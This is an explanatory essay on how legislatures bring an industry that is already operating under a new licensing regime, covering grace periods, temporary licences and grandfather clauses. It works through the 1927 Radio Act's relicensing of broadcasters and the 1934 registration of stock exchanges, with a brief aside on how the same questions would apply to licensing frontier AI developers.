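# Imposing new licensing regimes on industries already in operation

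## What changes when a working industry must be licensed

A licence is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. An authority grants licences to applicants who meet a set standard, and attaches conditions to them. Drivers, for example, must pass an examination to get a licence and can lose it by driving dangerously. Legislatures often decide to license an activity only after many people have taken it up. These people, the incumbents, are already working without the permission the new law requires, so the legislature has to decide how to treat them.

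The United States Congress faced that decision, or a similar one, three times in under thirty years. It addressed radio stations in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, stock exchanges in the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* and nuclear facilities in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The same problem arises in more ordinary trades, where the basic terms are easier to learn.

### The basic terms

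Registration is compulsory enrolment with a regulator. It can be almost automatic, as when a car owner fills in a form, pays a fee and receives a number plate. When it depends on meeting conditions, it differs from a licence mostly in name. Some firms need both. In Britain, cryptoasset firms have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, under rules against money laundering. A new regime will also require full authorisation. The FCA's *Cryptoassets*, a guide for applicants, says that registration will not convert into authorisation, so registered firms will have to make a new application.

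The cut-off date determines whether an operator, product or project counts as existing or new. When Scotland began to license holiday lets, the date was 1 October 2022. Anyone who had let a flat to tourists before then was an existing host, while anyone who started later was a new host and could not take a booking without a licence. The date also applied to each property. Under *Short term lets*, the Scottish Government's guidance for hosts, an existing host who adds a second flat after the cut-off counts as new for that flat.

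If the cutoff date falls after a scheme is approved, newcomers can still qualify as existing operators. The Scottish Parliament approved its scheme on 19 January 2022, and anyone who opened a holiday let in the next eight months counted as an existing host. This does little harm when incumbents gain only extra time, but it matters more when they gain something valuable. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, an economics paper on fishing and emissions rights, models firms that expect the government to give out free rights based on past use. To build up a record, these firms catch or emit more than they would have with no regulation. A legislature can prevent this by choosing a date that has already passed. Congress did so for one class of securities in an Act of 6 June 1934, which set the cutoff at 1 March that year.

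A grace period is a fixed time after a law takes effect during which existing businesses are not punished for operating without a licence. Existing hosts in Scotland had a year, until 1 October 2023, to apply. After that, they could operate lawfully only if they had a licence or a pending application.

A temporary licence lets an incumbent keep operating lawfully, under the regulator's conditions, until the regulator decides its full application. Britain used this approach in 2026 for firms offering "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers spread the cost of a purchase. According to Baker McKenzie's *FCA launches BNPL temporary permission regime* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lenders had to file a notification form and pay £280 by 1 July. A lender that missed the deadline and kept operating risked breaking the general ban on unauthorised financial business. Unlike a grace period, a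 temporary licence lets the regulator identify the firms in the market and can bind them to rules from the first day. Scottish councils could also issue temporary licences, and a host who held one had to meet all the mandatory conditions, which are mostly about safety.

A grandfather clause exempts incumbents from a new requirement or gives them the licence on easier terms. British drivers who passed their car test before 1 January 1997 may drive a lorry of up to 7.5 tonnes without another test. Commercial Motor's *Driving 7.5-tonne trucks* calls this "grandfather rights"; anyone who passed later has to take a separate test. The exemption covers only the older drivers' own driving. The British government's guidance *Supervise small lorry and minibus learner drivers* bars them from supervising a learner in such a lorry until they have passed the modern tests and waited three years. Someone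 who passed at seventeen in 1996 could still be relying on the exemption in the 2040s.

### Why incumbents are harder to license than entrants

A would-be entrant that is refused a license loses its plan and the application fee. An incumbent that is refused one can also lose its sunk investments, such as money spent on a transmitter or a plant that it cannot recover by selling. Even to qualify, an incumbent may have to rebuild to meet a standard that an entrant can meet by changing its plans. If the regulator closes an incumbent, its customers will complain and its lawyers will argue that the state has taken its property or punished it for conduct that was lawful at the time.

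Bruce Huber's *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011), a survey of how American environmental rules treat existing operators, argues that dealing with equipment already in use is a very different political challenge from setting ambitious standards for cars or chemicals not yet designed. The firms that a rule would burden have often been able to shape it.

A regulator can rarely close a whole industry while it reviews each operator, even when the politics allow it. According to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*, the United States had 732 broadcasting stations on 89 wavelengths when the Radio Act passed. Five new commissioners could not have heard 732 cases in a week, so requiring each station to have a hearing before it could transmit would have shut down American broadcasting. Congress also planned for continuity in 1954, before a nuclear power industry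 existed. It let the Atomic Energy Commission revoke a plant's licence and then take over and run the plant, with compensation, if the public needed it to keep operating.

Incumbents are easier to judge than entrants in one respect, because a regulator can look at what a station or an exchange has already done, whereas an entrant can offer only promises. This is a reason to examine incumbents properly, but it does not determine how long they may operate while the regulator does so.

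Governments usually soften the change. Huber divides this "transition relief" into time and money, and finds that environmental law most often gives time, ranging from a short delay to a permanent exemption. Some laws give no relief, and a few put extra burdens on incumbents, such as liability for conduct that was legal at the time. One of Huber's examples of full exemption is the lawnmower, which its owner may use for as long as it runs, even if the law requires later models to be cleaner. This is tolerable because the lawnmower will wear out, but a company can operate indefinitely, so the same exemption given to a company may never end.

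### The four questions

Any law that imposes a licence on a working industry has to answer four questions, and a law that is silent on one of them leaves the answer to regulators or courts:

1. When does unlicensed operation become illegal?
2. What status do incumbents have until the regulator judges them?
3. What test must they pass?
4. What do they keep from before?

The ban on operating without a licence can start on different dates for different operators. In Scotland it started a year earlier for new short-term let hosts than for existing hosts who had not applied. In 1927 Congress banned unlicensed radio transmission immediately, but for sixty days it exempted holders of licences under the 1912 radio law from punishment.

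While existing firms wait for a licence, their position depends on how quickly the regulator decides and what they may do in the meantime. Scotland gave its councils twelve months to decide on an application from an existing short-term let host, with a possible three-month suspension to resolve planning problems. *The Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982 (Licensing of Short-term Lets) Order 2022* also allowed a host who had applied in time to keep operating until any appeal was over. A host who was refused and did not appeal had 28 days to stop.

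Under the plan for British cryptoasset firms, a firm's right to keep trading while it waits for a decision depends on when it applies. The FCA set an expected application window of 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. A firm that applies within the window can generally continue trading until it has a final decision, even if the new regime starts first. A firm that applies late and is still waiting when the regime starts may only carry out contracts it has already signed, and cannot take new business even from existing customers. This seems sensible, because it gives firms a strong reason to apply on time and protects customers in the middle of a contract if a firm applies late.

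The main choice about the test is whether incumbents must pass the same one as new entrants. Scotland applied its mandatory conditions to every short-term let, while the pre-1997 drivers had no new test to pass. Some laws take a middle course, setting one standard for everyone but giving incumbents longer to meet it.

Incumbents may keep such things as contracts, products already sold, a place on the radio dial, or the right to sue. In 1927 Congress required every applicant for a station licence to sign a waiver of any right to a wavelength based on having used it before. By contrast, in 1934 it required stock exchanges to sign an agreement to obey the new Act, but specified that signing did not waive any constitutional right or any right to contest a rule.

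### Three American laws

| | Radio Act | Securities Exchange Act | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 February 1927 | 6 June 1934 | 30 August 1954 |
| Regulator | Federal Radio Commission (new) | Securities and Exchange Commission (new) | Atomic Energy Commission (existing, with new licensing powers) |
| Already operating | 732 broadcasting stations | About 30 stock exchanges | Contractors running government plants |
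| Ban begins | At once, with 60 days' grace for holders of old licences | 1 October 1934 | At once |
| Status until judged | Grace period, then temporary permits | Lawful until the ban; temporary relief for small exchanges and listed securities | Contractors needed no licence |
| Test | "Public convenience, interest, or necessity" | Ability to comply, and rules that protect investors | Useful purpose, safety and national defence |
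| Kept from before | No claim to a wavelength | Own rules, where consistent with the Act | Work under government contract |

Of the three examples, only radio is a true case of relicensing. Every station had to apply, whatever authorisation it already held, and the Federal Radio Commission (1927) ended the temporary permits and introduced new licences from 15 June of that year.

Congress required stock exchanges to register, a milder requirement, but approval was not automatic. The Commission had thirty days to decide on an application and could register an exchange only if it found the exchange's rules "just and adequate to insure fair dealing". It could exempt an exchange whose trading was too small to make registration worthwhile. Time later counted 30 exchanges, including Honolulu and Manila, of which 21 had registered and the rest were temporarily exempt. The New York Stock Exchange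 handled about 86% of the trade by value and the New York Curb Exchange another 9%. The Commission could therefore cover nearly all the trade by regulating two markets in one city, an advantage the radio commissioners did not have.

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, there was no private reactor industry to license. The government owned the special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and contractors ran its plants. Congress exempted work done under contract for the Atomic Energy Commission from licensing. It also allowed commercial licences for a type of reactor only after the Commission had found in writing that the type was developed enough to be of practical value. The Act is therefore good evidence on licensing an industry before it exists and on leaving existing operators outside a new regime, but poor evidence on how to bring those operators in.

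### What a licence does for inspection

To inspect an unlicensed business, an official generally needs the owner's consent or a legal power to compel access. Once the business needs a licence, the legislature can make access a condition of operating, and a firm that turns an inspector away risks losing its right to trade.

Each of the three Acts let the government inspect operators and withdraw their permission to operate. In 1927 Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to inspect all transmitting apparatus to check that it complied with the law and the station's licence, and let the radio commission revoke the licence of a station that broke the rules. Registered exchanges had to open their records to examination at any time, and could lose their registration for violating the Act. The Atomic Energy Commission could inspect licensed activities, and could revoke a licence if an inspection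 found something that would have justified refusing it originally.

Licensing does not give officials an unlimited right to enter premises. In Scotland, if a host refuses to admit officials to a holiday let, they can use force only with a warrant from a sheriff or a justice of the peace. Where officials have the right to inspect only licensed activities, they may be unable to inspect an existing business during a grace period, but may be able to inspect one with a temporary licence.

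### Three terms from AI

The four questions would arise again if a legislature required the companies that build the most capable AI systems to hold a licence, since those companies already have products in use and others in development.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which a developer can estimate before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

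A training run produces a model through weeks or months of computation that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. A run under way on the cut-off date resembles a radio station that was half-built when the Act took effect in 1927. Congress denied a licence to such a station if its owner kept building without first getting a construction permit.

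An open-weight model has trained parameters that other people can download and run on their own machines. The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Refusing a licence could take a radio station off the air, but it would leave those copies running.

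## Relicensing every operator: radio, 1927 to 1928

When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, American radio stations already held federal licences under a 1912 law. That law, written for wireless telegraphy before anyone was broadcasting music or speech to the public, made it a misdemeanour to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. When broadcasting grew rapidly after 1920, the Department of Commerce used these licences to manage it. The department assigned each station a wavelength, kept the wavelengths of stations in the same city well apart, and sometimes fixed the hours when a station could transmit. It was doubtful whether the 1912 law allowed any of this, and the system collapsed in 1926 because of that doubt.

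### The breakdown of 1926

The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* traces the trouble to a 1923 appeals court ruling that the Secretary of Commerce had to license anyone who met the law's requirements, though he still set the terms on which stations operated. The Zenith Radio Corporation's licence for a station at Mount Prospect, Illinois, allowed it to broadcast on 332.4 metres for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broke these terms by broadcasting outside those hours on 329.5 metres, a wavelength reserved for Canada. The government prosecuted, and nobody disputed the facts.

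In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson found for the company. The 1912 law listed the regulations and gave the Secretary no power to add to them, so Zenith committed no crime by ignoring a licence term that went beyond the list. Congress had also set no standard for how the Secretary should divide time between Zenith and General Electric, and Wilkerson doubted that the Constitution allowed such an open-ended power. Because this was a criminal case, he resolved the ambiguity in Zenith's favour.

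In July 1926 the Attorney General also concluded that the Secretary could not assign wavelengths, refuse licences, or limit a station's power or hours. The Department still had to issue licences, but they no longer restrained anyone. About 250 new stations then came on the air, according to a speech by Orestes Caldwell, one of the first radio commissioners, which the Federal Radio Commission reprinted for Congress. He said that older stations moved to wavelengths they liked better, and some raised their power five or ten times.

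Engineers wanted stations in the same city to be 50 kilocycles (a unit of frequency) apart, but gaps of 10, 5 and even 2 kilocycles appeared. The regular channels were 10 kilocycles apart, and a station operating between two of them spoiled reception on both as well as on its own frequency. By early 1927 there were 129 stations doing this, and 41 American stations were on or overlapping the six wavelengths reserved for Canada.

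The 250 newcomers made the later transition harder. Each could get a valid 1912 licence because the Secretary could not refuse one, so each counted as an incumbent when the new Act passed. They made up about a third of the 732 stations the Commission had to deal with. Congress set no earlier cut-off date to separate them from stations that had been broadcasting for years.

Stations had also begun to claim their wavelengths as property, and in November 1926 an Illinois court upheld one such claim, in a case known as *Oak Leaves*. The U.S. Congress responded with a stopgap joint resolution, *Limiting the time for which licenses for radio transmission may be granted* (1926), approved on 8 December. It limited new and renewed broadcasting licences to ninety days and required applicants for them to sign a waiver of any right, as against the United States, to a wavelength they had used or been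 licensed to use. The resolution affected a station only when it next needed a licence, and the Radio Act replaced the resolution eleven weeks later.

### What the Act required of existing stations

In the Radio Act, the U.S. Congress supplied the express authority and the standard that Wilkerson had found missing. It empowered a new five-member commission to assign frequencies, transmitting power and hours as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required.

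Section 1 banned transmission without a licence under the new Act. The ban covered any signal that crossed a state line or interfered with one that did, which in practice meant broadcasting generally. The section allowed private use of the channels "but not the ownership thereof", and provided that a licence gave no right beyond its own terms and period.

Section 5 carried over the waiver. Every station now needed a new licence, so every station had to sign the waiver, including those whose old licences had not come up for renewal during the winter. The waiver applied only to claims against the regulatory powers of the United States, and neither version mentioned claims against other broadcasters.

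Section 9 capped a broadcasting licence at three years but set no minimum. The lack of a minimum turned out to matter more than the cap, because it let the Commission decide how often a station had to apply for renewal. Under section 14, the Commission could revoke a licence only for a cause such as a false statement or a broken rule. It had to give thirty days' notice, and a station that asked for a hearing kept its licence until the hearing was over. When a licence expired, however, section 11 allowed the Commission to renew it only if it found that renewal would serve the public interest. If it did not reach that finding from the papers, it had to offer the station a hearing. This was a show-cause hearing, where the incumbent had to prove that it deserved to keep operating. Even a station that had broken no rules could therefore be called to justify itself whenever its licence ran out.

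Section 21 required a permit for any station construction that "is begun or is continued" after the Act took effect, so half-built stations needed one too. The permit set the earliest and latest dates for going on the air, and the owner lost it if the station was not ready in time, unless the delay was outside the owner's control. Once the owner had built what the permit described, the Commission had to grant a licence unless something new had come to light that made the station contrary to the public interest.

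Section 39 repealed the 1912 law and stated that the repeal did not allow anyone to keep transmitting without a new licence. Section 40 gave holders of 1912 licences the sixty-day grace period, with no conditions. During that period, they were exempt from the penalty for transmitting without a new licence, which was a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

Congress expected the job to be short, so it gave the Commission its licensing powers for one year, after which most of them were to pass to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, Congress extended the arrangement in March 1928 and March 1929, then stopped setting an end date in December 1929.

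### Temporary permits and sixty-day licences

The sixty days began on 23 February, but the commissioners did not meet until 15 March, which left them forty days. They had little money and a small office staff, and worked in rooms borrowed from the Department of Commerce.

At its first meeting, the Commission extended every amateur and ship licence until further notice, and two weeks later it did the same for coastal, experimental and point-to-point stations. This deferred decisions on thousands of operators, since amateurs alone numbered nearly 17,000 in 1928. Many of these licences were still running on blanket extensions at the end of that year. The Commission could wait because the emergency was in broadcasting.

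The Commission then had to find out who was broadcasting. The Department's files recorded what applicants had asked for, but did not reliably show what power or hours a station was using or, in some cases, even whether it was on the air. The Commission sent every broadcaster a questionnaire about its station, its past service to the public and its plans, and required sworn statements in the new licence applications. Under the Act, knowingly swearing a false oath was a crime, and a false statement was a ground for revoking a licence. According to its chairman, the Commission had a complete picture of the industry within six weeks. He may have overstated this, but the method was sound because it used the licence applications to take a census of the industry at the applicants' expense.

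On 5 April the Commission announced that it would give a temporary permit to every holder of a 1912 licence whose new application arrived by 24 April. After that date, anyone broadcasting without a permit or a licence was breaking the law. Each permit lasted until the Commission decided the full application, unless the Commission withdrew it sooner.

The permits were meant mainly to protect broadcasters from prosecution, but they also imposed some rules. The Commission issued none for the frequencies between channels, so all 129 stations there had to move, and it expected them to do so within about ten days. It cleared the Canadian channels completely. It also set a maximum power for each station, lowering it for many in crowded residential districts. Further orders in the next two weeks limited stations to half a kilocycle of drift from their assigned frequencies and required them to announce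 their call letters every fifteen minutes, partly so that listeners could help check compliance. The Commission could take all these steps without deciding which stations should be allowed to stay on the air.

The harder decisions came with the full licences. On 24 May the Commission announced a frequency plan that gave practically every station a new assignment. The plan was due to take effect on 1 June, but the Commission delayed it by two weeks to give stations time to change their equipment. From 15 June it licensed the existing stations for sixty days.

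In the same announcement, the commission admitted that no plan could end interference unless it began by removing at least 400 stations, but it removed none. Congress had given it no power to buy or condemn stations, and it was wary of any "unconstitutional exercise of arbitrary authority". It chose to fit every station in, often by making stations share a frequency and divide the hours, and to see what happened.

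A station that disliked its assignment could get a hearing, but it had to keep to the assignment in the meantime and show which other station should give way. The Commission held sixteen such hearings by the end of June. The first was for WJAZ, the Zenith station at Mount Prospect, which asked for a better frequency and was refused. Of the fifteen results in the Commission's list, eleven were refusals.

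The Federal Radio Commission (1928), in its second report to Congress, said that under the plan reception had improved in the big cities, where stations had been too close together on the dial, but admitted that it was still bad in the countryside. When two stations transmit on nearly the same frequency, a receiver picks up the difference between them as a whistle, called a heterodyne, which can spoil reception far beyond the area where either programme is clear. Moving stations around could not cure this while so many shared each channel. In November 1927 the Commission ordered stations on one part of the dial to clear their channels of whistles by agreement among themselves, and threatened hearings if they failed.

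Between August 1927 and November 1928, the Commission renewed or extended the broadcasters' licences twelve times, usually for a month or two. Some of these short renewals were deliberate, since the Commission wanted to test its assignments through a winter, when signals travel furthest. Many were due to a lack of people. Two of the five original commissioners died and a third resigned before the end of November 1927, and for several months only one sitting commissioner had Senate confirmation. The Commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August.

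The short licences allowed the Commission to remove stations, but it rarely did so in the first year. There were 698 licensed stations on 1 July 1927 and about 696 a year later. Between March 1927 and June 1928, 47 stations gave up their licences voluntarily, and the Commission granted 32 construction permits for new stations, mostly in the South.

Broadcasters had to buy equipment and sign up advertisers without knowing whether they would have a licence in three months. In the early 1930s the trade magazine Broadcasting was still complaining that the Commission issued short licences although the Act allowed three years. It argued that the industry had put up with short licences while broadcasting was young, and that they now caused many of the industry's problems.

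### General Order 32

Congress forced the Commission to move faster by passing the Davis amendment in March 1928, after Southern politicians complained that their region had too few stations. The amendment was named after Ewin Davis, a Tennessee congressman. The Act had divided the country into five zones. The amendment required the Commission to give each zone, as nearly as possible, an equal share of licences, wavelengths, hours and power, and to divide each zone's share among its states by population. The fourth zone, which ran from Indiana to the Dakotas, had 206 stations, while the second had 112. The Commission could not work out quotas until it knew roughly how many stations would remain.

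On 25 May 1928 the Commission issued General Order 32, which named 164 stations whose renewal applications had not satisfied it that they served the public interest. The order extended their licences to 1 August and set a hearing in Washington for 9 July. The Commission had chosen the stations using its radio supervisors' reports, other records, and renewal forms filed in January. These forms asked for more detail about programmes, advertising and network connections than the first questionnaire had. The Commission also took the quotas into account, and 91 of the 164 stations were in the fourth zone.

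About 110 stations appeared and another 14 or so sent affidavits. The commissioners split into two panels, sat late most evenings, and finished in two weeks. They then heard three radio engineers testify about how many stations could broadcast at once without ruining reception, and applied that evidence to every case. Each panel had to study the evidence the other had heard, so the decisions did not come until the week of 20 August.

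The licences would have run out before then, so the Commission extended them for another month, on the condition that the extension would not count as evidence that a station served the public interest. The Commission treated any station that stayed on the air as having agreed to this. Stations therefore could not argue that the Commission, by letting them continue, had already found them worth licensing.

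| Outcome under General Order 32 | Stations |
|---|---|
| No adverse action | 81 |
| Power substantially reduced | 12 |
| Placed on probation | 4 |
| Kept through merger with another station | 5 |
| Deleted by default | 32 |
| Deleted by decision | 26 |
| Deleted after surrendering the licence | 4 |
| Total | 164 |

In more than half of the 62 deletions, the Commission made no judgment, because the owners either gave up their licences or did not defend them. The Commission closed 26 of the 128 stations that did make a case, about one in five. Having to defend a licence evidently removed more stations than the Commission's rulings did. It may have removed stations short of money as readily as bad ones, since a trip to Washington was a serious expense for a small broadcaster in Iowa, though the Commission did accept written evidence.

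The order was at most a modest success. It led to 62 closures, less than a sixth of the 400 that the Commission had thought necessary a year earlier. Every station that wanted a hearing got one, and three of them had gone to court by October.

The Commission treated portable stations, which moved from town to town, far more bluntly. They had poor equipment and caused interference wherever they went, so in May 1928 the Commission announced that it would license none after 1 July. Abolishing the whole class was much easier than choosing which stations within a class to keep. Thirteen stopped broadcasting. Two of them settled in one place and got licences as low-powered fixed stations. The Commission offered the owners a hearing, but they kept asking for postponements and it had not taken place by the autumn.

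### General Order 40

The remaining stations had to fit on 90 channels. Engineers who advised the Commission in the spring of 1928 wanted to give 50 of them to one station each, so that rural listeners could hear a distant programme without a background whistle. They would have put an average of two and a half regional stations on each of another 36 channels and crowded the small local stations onto the last four. That August, the magazine Radio Broadcast (1928) similarly estimated that no more than 160 stations of 500 and 5,000 watts could operate at once on 85 wavelengths, with a couple of hundred more on the other four. The broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to change as little as the law allowed.

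General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, set aside 40 clear channels, eight for each of the five zones, and allowed only one station to operate on each at night. Another 40 channels, most of them shared between two or three zones, went to regional stations of up to 1,000 watts. Four channels were for stations of up to 5,000 watts in two or more zones, and six were for local stations of up to 100 watts in all five zones. A later order capped power on the clear channels at 25,000 watts, with trials at 50,000. The new assignments did not take effect until 11 November, to give stations time to alter and test their equipment.

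By the Commission's count, the plan created 315 full-time positions: 40 on the clear channels, 125 regional and 150 local. In 1927 the Commission had said that at least 400 of 732 stations had to go, which would have left about 330. The plan therefore provided roughly the capacity the Commission had always thought the band could bear, but about 620 stations were still licensed to use it. The Commission fitted them in by rationing hours. Two or more stations often shared a position, and others could broadcast only in the daytime, when signals do not carry as far. An incumbent could lose most of its airtime and still hold a licence.

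The chairman, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan. He read the Davis amendment as calling for gradual change as applications came in, rather than one reshuffle of the whole band, and thought some stations were given too much power. The majority expected excellent reception on 80% of the channels and received fewer complaints than it had feared. Even so, the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1929) listed "eliminating erroneous or impracticable features" of the allocation among the commission's main work of the following year.

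### Who gained

The usual justification for relicensing every radio operator is that the airwaves were in chaos and only the government could restore order. Some economists think order already existed and Congress destroyed it.

Their best-known advocate is Thomas Hazlett. Before 1927, the Department of Commerce enforced a rule of first come, first served. In a 2017 essay published by Clemson University, Hazlett attacks a later Supreme Court opinion which held that the government had left frequencies entirely to the private sector in that period and that chaos resulted. His *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* cites research suggesting that first come, first served was the best available way to establish rights to frequencies. Owners registered their rights with the Department and could easily buy and sell them, according to a Hoover Institution summary of the argument. *Oak Leaves*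 suggested that courts would protect the same rights once the Department stopped enforcing them.

On this view, the main purpose of relicensing was to obtain the waiver. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) quotes Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, as saying the aim was "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths or vested rights of any kind".

Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, distinguishes three explanations for why Congress wanted this. The economist Ronald Coase thought in 1959 that lawmakers had mistakenly overlooked the option of property rights. Another possibility is that Congress was trying to serve the public. Hazlett himself thinks lawmakers understood the property rights option well and rejected it out of self-interest, since politicians gained control over who could broadcast and the large stations gained protection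 from competitors. As evidence, he notes that Congress re-enacted the 1927 Act as a whole in 1934, after seeing its results.

The economists are right about the chronology. Commissioner Caldwell, who had every reason to blame the market, spoke of "five years of orderly development" before July 1926 and said the anarchy began the following month. Their explanation of the breakdown is less convincing. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, stopped enforcing the old rule to get regulation started. But the government had prosecuted Zenith and lost. Hoover could perhaps have tried another court, but only against the Attorney General's advice.

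*Oak Leaves* is also weak support for so large a claim. It was a single ruling by a state court, and many of the 732 stations could be heard across several states. Judges might have worked out a full system of rights in a few years, but Congress gave them about three months. A first-come rule would at least have ranked the 250 latecomers behind the existing stations, whereas the Commission gave them the same temporary permits as everyone else.

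Parts of the Act are hard to explain as a bargain with the biggest firms. Congress barred the Commission from licensing any company that a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio, and it required a station that gave airtime to one candidate for office to offer the same to the others. These clauses are consistent with a fear that a few owners would control political debate. However, they did not decide who got the best frequencies, and the critics have a stronger case that the biggest firms were favoured there.

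Critics complained that the clear channels went mostly to stations affiliated with the networks, or "chains", which supplied the same programme to many stations at once. The Commission denied favouring them. It said that it chose stations for their history, standing, popularity, quality of equipment and compliance with the rules, and that many joined a network only after getting a good assignment. It gave the example of WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, whose power it raised in June 1928 so that President Coolidge could have good reception at his summer home. WEBC joined a large chain soon afterwards.

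Both sides could be right. Good apparatus and a large audience cost money, so a neutral test of quality would favour the kind of station a network wanted.

The Commission's next step suggests that network programmes were common on the clear channels. In September 1928 it barred clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from carrying the same programme for more than an hour an evening, with a few exceptions. Listeners protested at once. The Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) records that the Commission postponed the rule five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it had taken effect. By the end of 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, just over half of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three networks, and network stations used 97% of all night-time broadcasting power. Those figures also reflect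 ten years of mergers, contracts and later licensing decisions, so they cannot show how much of the imbalance the 1928 allocation caused.

Existing stations as a group did well against newcomers. In April 1927 Commissioner Henry Bellows said the Commission could offer several hundred applicants for construction permits nothing but its regrets. At the public hearings that spring, the industry's representatives had unanimously opposed widening the broadcast band to make room for more stations. Their opposition was defensible, because the Commission thought an immediate change would inconvenience listeners, but a wider band would also have let in competitors.

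The waiver ended any legal claim to a wavelength based on earlier use, but incumbents still benefited from their past operation. When two stations wanted the same frequency, the Commission asked each for its record of service, and an established station had one to show.

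## Temporary registration: stock exchanges, 1934 to 1935

Congress wrote much more of the transition into the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 than it had into the radio law. The radio law gave stations sixty days' grace but didn't say what should happen afterwards, so the commissioners had to improvise temporary permits. The 1934 Act set separate dates for the regulator to start work, for exchanges to apply and for unregistered trading to become illegal. It also let companies whose shares and bonds were already on an exchange wait up to nine months before meeting the full disclosure requirements.

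A stock exchange in 1934 was a private association with its own constitution. Its members bought and sold for customers as brokers or on their own account as dealers, and many did both.

### The order of the dates

Section 5 of the Act banned the use of the mails or interstate communications to trade on any exchange that was neither registered nor exempt. The ban applied to brokers and dealers as well as to the exchange, so an exchange that ignored the law would have exposed its members to prosecution. For a wilful violation, a person could be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, and an exchange could be fined up to $500,000.

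The U.S. Congress spread the start of the Act over several dates:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 6 June 1934 | The President signed the Act |
| 1 July 1934 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could organise and investigate |
| 1 September 1934 | Exchanges and companies could apply for registration |
| 1 October 1934 | The ban began, along with limits on credit and duties to keep records and file reports |
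| 1 July 1935 | Temporary registration of listed securities ended |
| 1 June 1936 | Permission to keep trading certain unlisted securities ended |
| 1 July 1937 | Credit limits could apply to loans made before the Act |

The SEC had thirty days to rule on an application, so an exchange that applied on 1 September could expect an answer by the time the ban began. The commissioners first met on 2 July, which gave them two months before September to decide what to ask of the exchanges. In August they held hearings with the exchanges and published their requirements.

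The bans on faking trades to move a price took effect on 1 July, but they applied to nothing until October because they covered only securities registered on a national exchange, and none were registered before then.

Congress treated existing loans more leniently than existing exchanges. Many investors bought shares "on margin", with money borrowed from a broker. The Act told the Federal Reserve Board to limit such loans before 1 October. The standard limit for a new loan was 55% of the share's market price, or up to 75% if the price had not risen far above its low of the previous three years. Loans made before the Act were exempt until July 1937, even if the borrower renewed them, because applying the limits at once could have forced borrowers to sell shares to repay part of their debt. The Board could still make rules to stop borrowers from stretching the exemption by adding or swapping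 securities.

### How an exchange registered

An exchange applied by sending the SEC its constitution, its rules and information about its organisation and members. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, a history of the agency under its first chairman, Joseph Kennedy, the SEC set thirteen requirements in all, including statistics on the exchange's operations.

The agreement to obey the Act also required the exchange to enforce it on its members as far as its powers allowed. The agreement covered rules "made or to be made", so exchanges were promising to enforce rules not yet written.

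The exchange's own rules had to let it expel, suspend or otherwise discipline a member for conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade". They also had to state that a wilful breach of the Act was such conduct, so that the exchange could punish a member for it without waiting for a prosecutor.

SEC staff quickly checked these documents against the Act's test. In a memorandum of 9 November, the SEC (1934) counted about 23 registered exchanges. The Historical Society counts 25 within a month, which looks slightly too high, since the SEC (1936) counted only 24 applications in its first annual report.

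The annual report for the year to 30 June 1935 shows 21 registered exchanges at the end of that year. The New York Mining Exchange shut down after the SEC looked into its affairs, and the New York Produce Exchange stopped offering securities trading. The Los Angeles Curb Exchange merged with the Los Angeles Stock Exchange, and the SEC checked the merged exchange against the statutory test before letting it continue.

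### Small exchanges that asked for exemption

Another 19 exchanges applied for the exemption that the Act offered to small markets. The SEC gave them temporary exemptions while it checked their rules, members and volume, and the finances of the companies whose securities they traded. It sent investigators to seven exchanges in the far West, four in the Midwest, three in the South and two in New England.

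Together the two groups made 43 applications. One came from an exchange founded in Manila in 1935. The other 42 suggest that about forty exchanges were operating when the ban began, more than the thirty that Time counted later.

Three of the exchanges that sought exemption closed after the SEC investigated them: the California Stock Exchange, the Boston Curb Exchange and the Hartford Stock Exchange. The SEC (1934) described two of these cases in a memorandum of 23 November. At a hearing on the Boston Curb, examiners received evidence that people were using the exchange to help sell securities that had failed to get registration in Massachusetts, and that the exchange was violating the new federal Act. The exchange closed before the hearing ended. The Hartford exchange withdrew its application during the investigation, so it could trade only until the general exemption for applicants expired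 on 1 December.

A fourth, the Philippine Stock Exchange, closed in March 1935, leaving 15 with temporary exemptions at the end of June. The SEC had evidently extended the December deadline for them. Two of the 15, in Spokane and Chicago, gave up on exemption and qualified for full registration that autumn.

As in radio, investigation removed some weak operators before the regulator had to rule on them. The temporary exemption was useful because it let a small exchange keep operating legally without committing the SEC to a decision, and gave the exchange a reason to cooperate. But it also meant that an exchange could go on trading for most of a year under an exemption it might not deserve.

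### Moving listed securities to permanent registration

Registering the exchanges was a smaller job than registering the thousands of securities traded on them. Section 12 also barred trading on an exchange in any security that was not registered. To register a security, the company that issued it had to disclose its finances, its directors' pay, its main shareholders and its important contracts.

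An early version of the bill would have given companies very little time to register their securities. The New York Stock Exchange complained that they would have to file by 1 September 1934 to be ready for the ban on trading unregistered securities. In the final Act, Congress let the SEC temporarily register securities that were already listed when their exchange registered. Companies did not have to meet the ordinary disclosure requirements for temporary registration, but it could not last beyond 1 July 1935.

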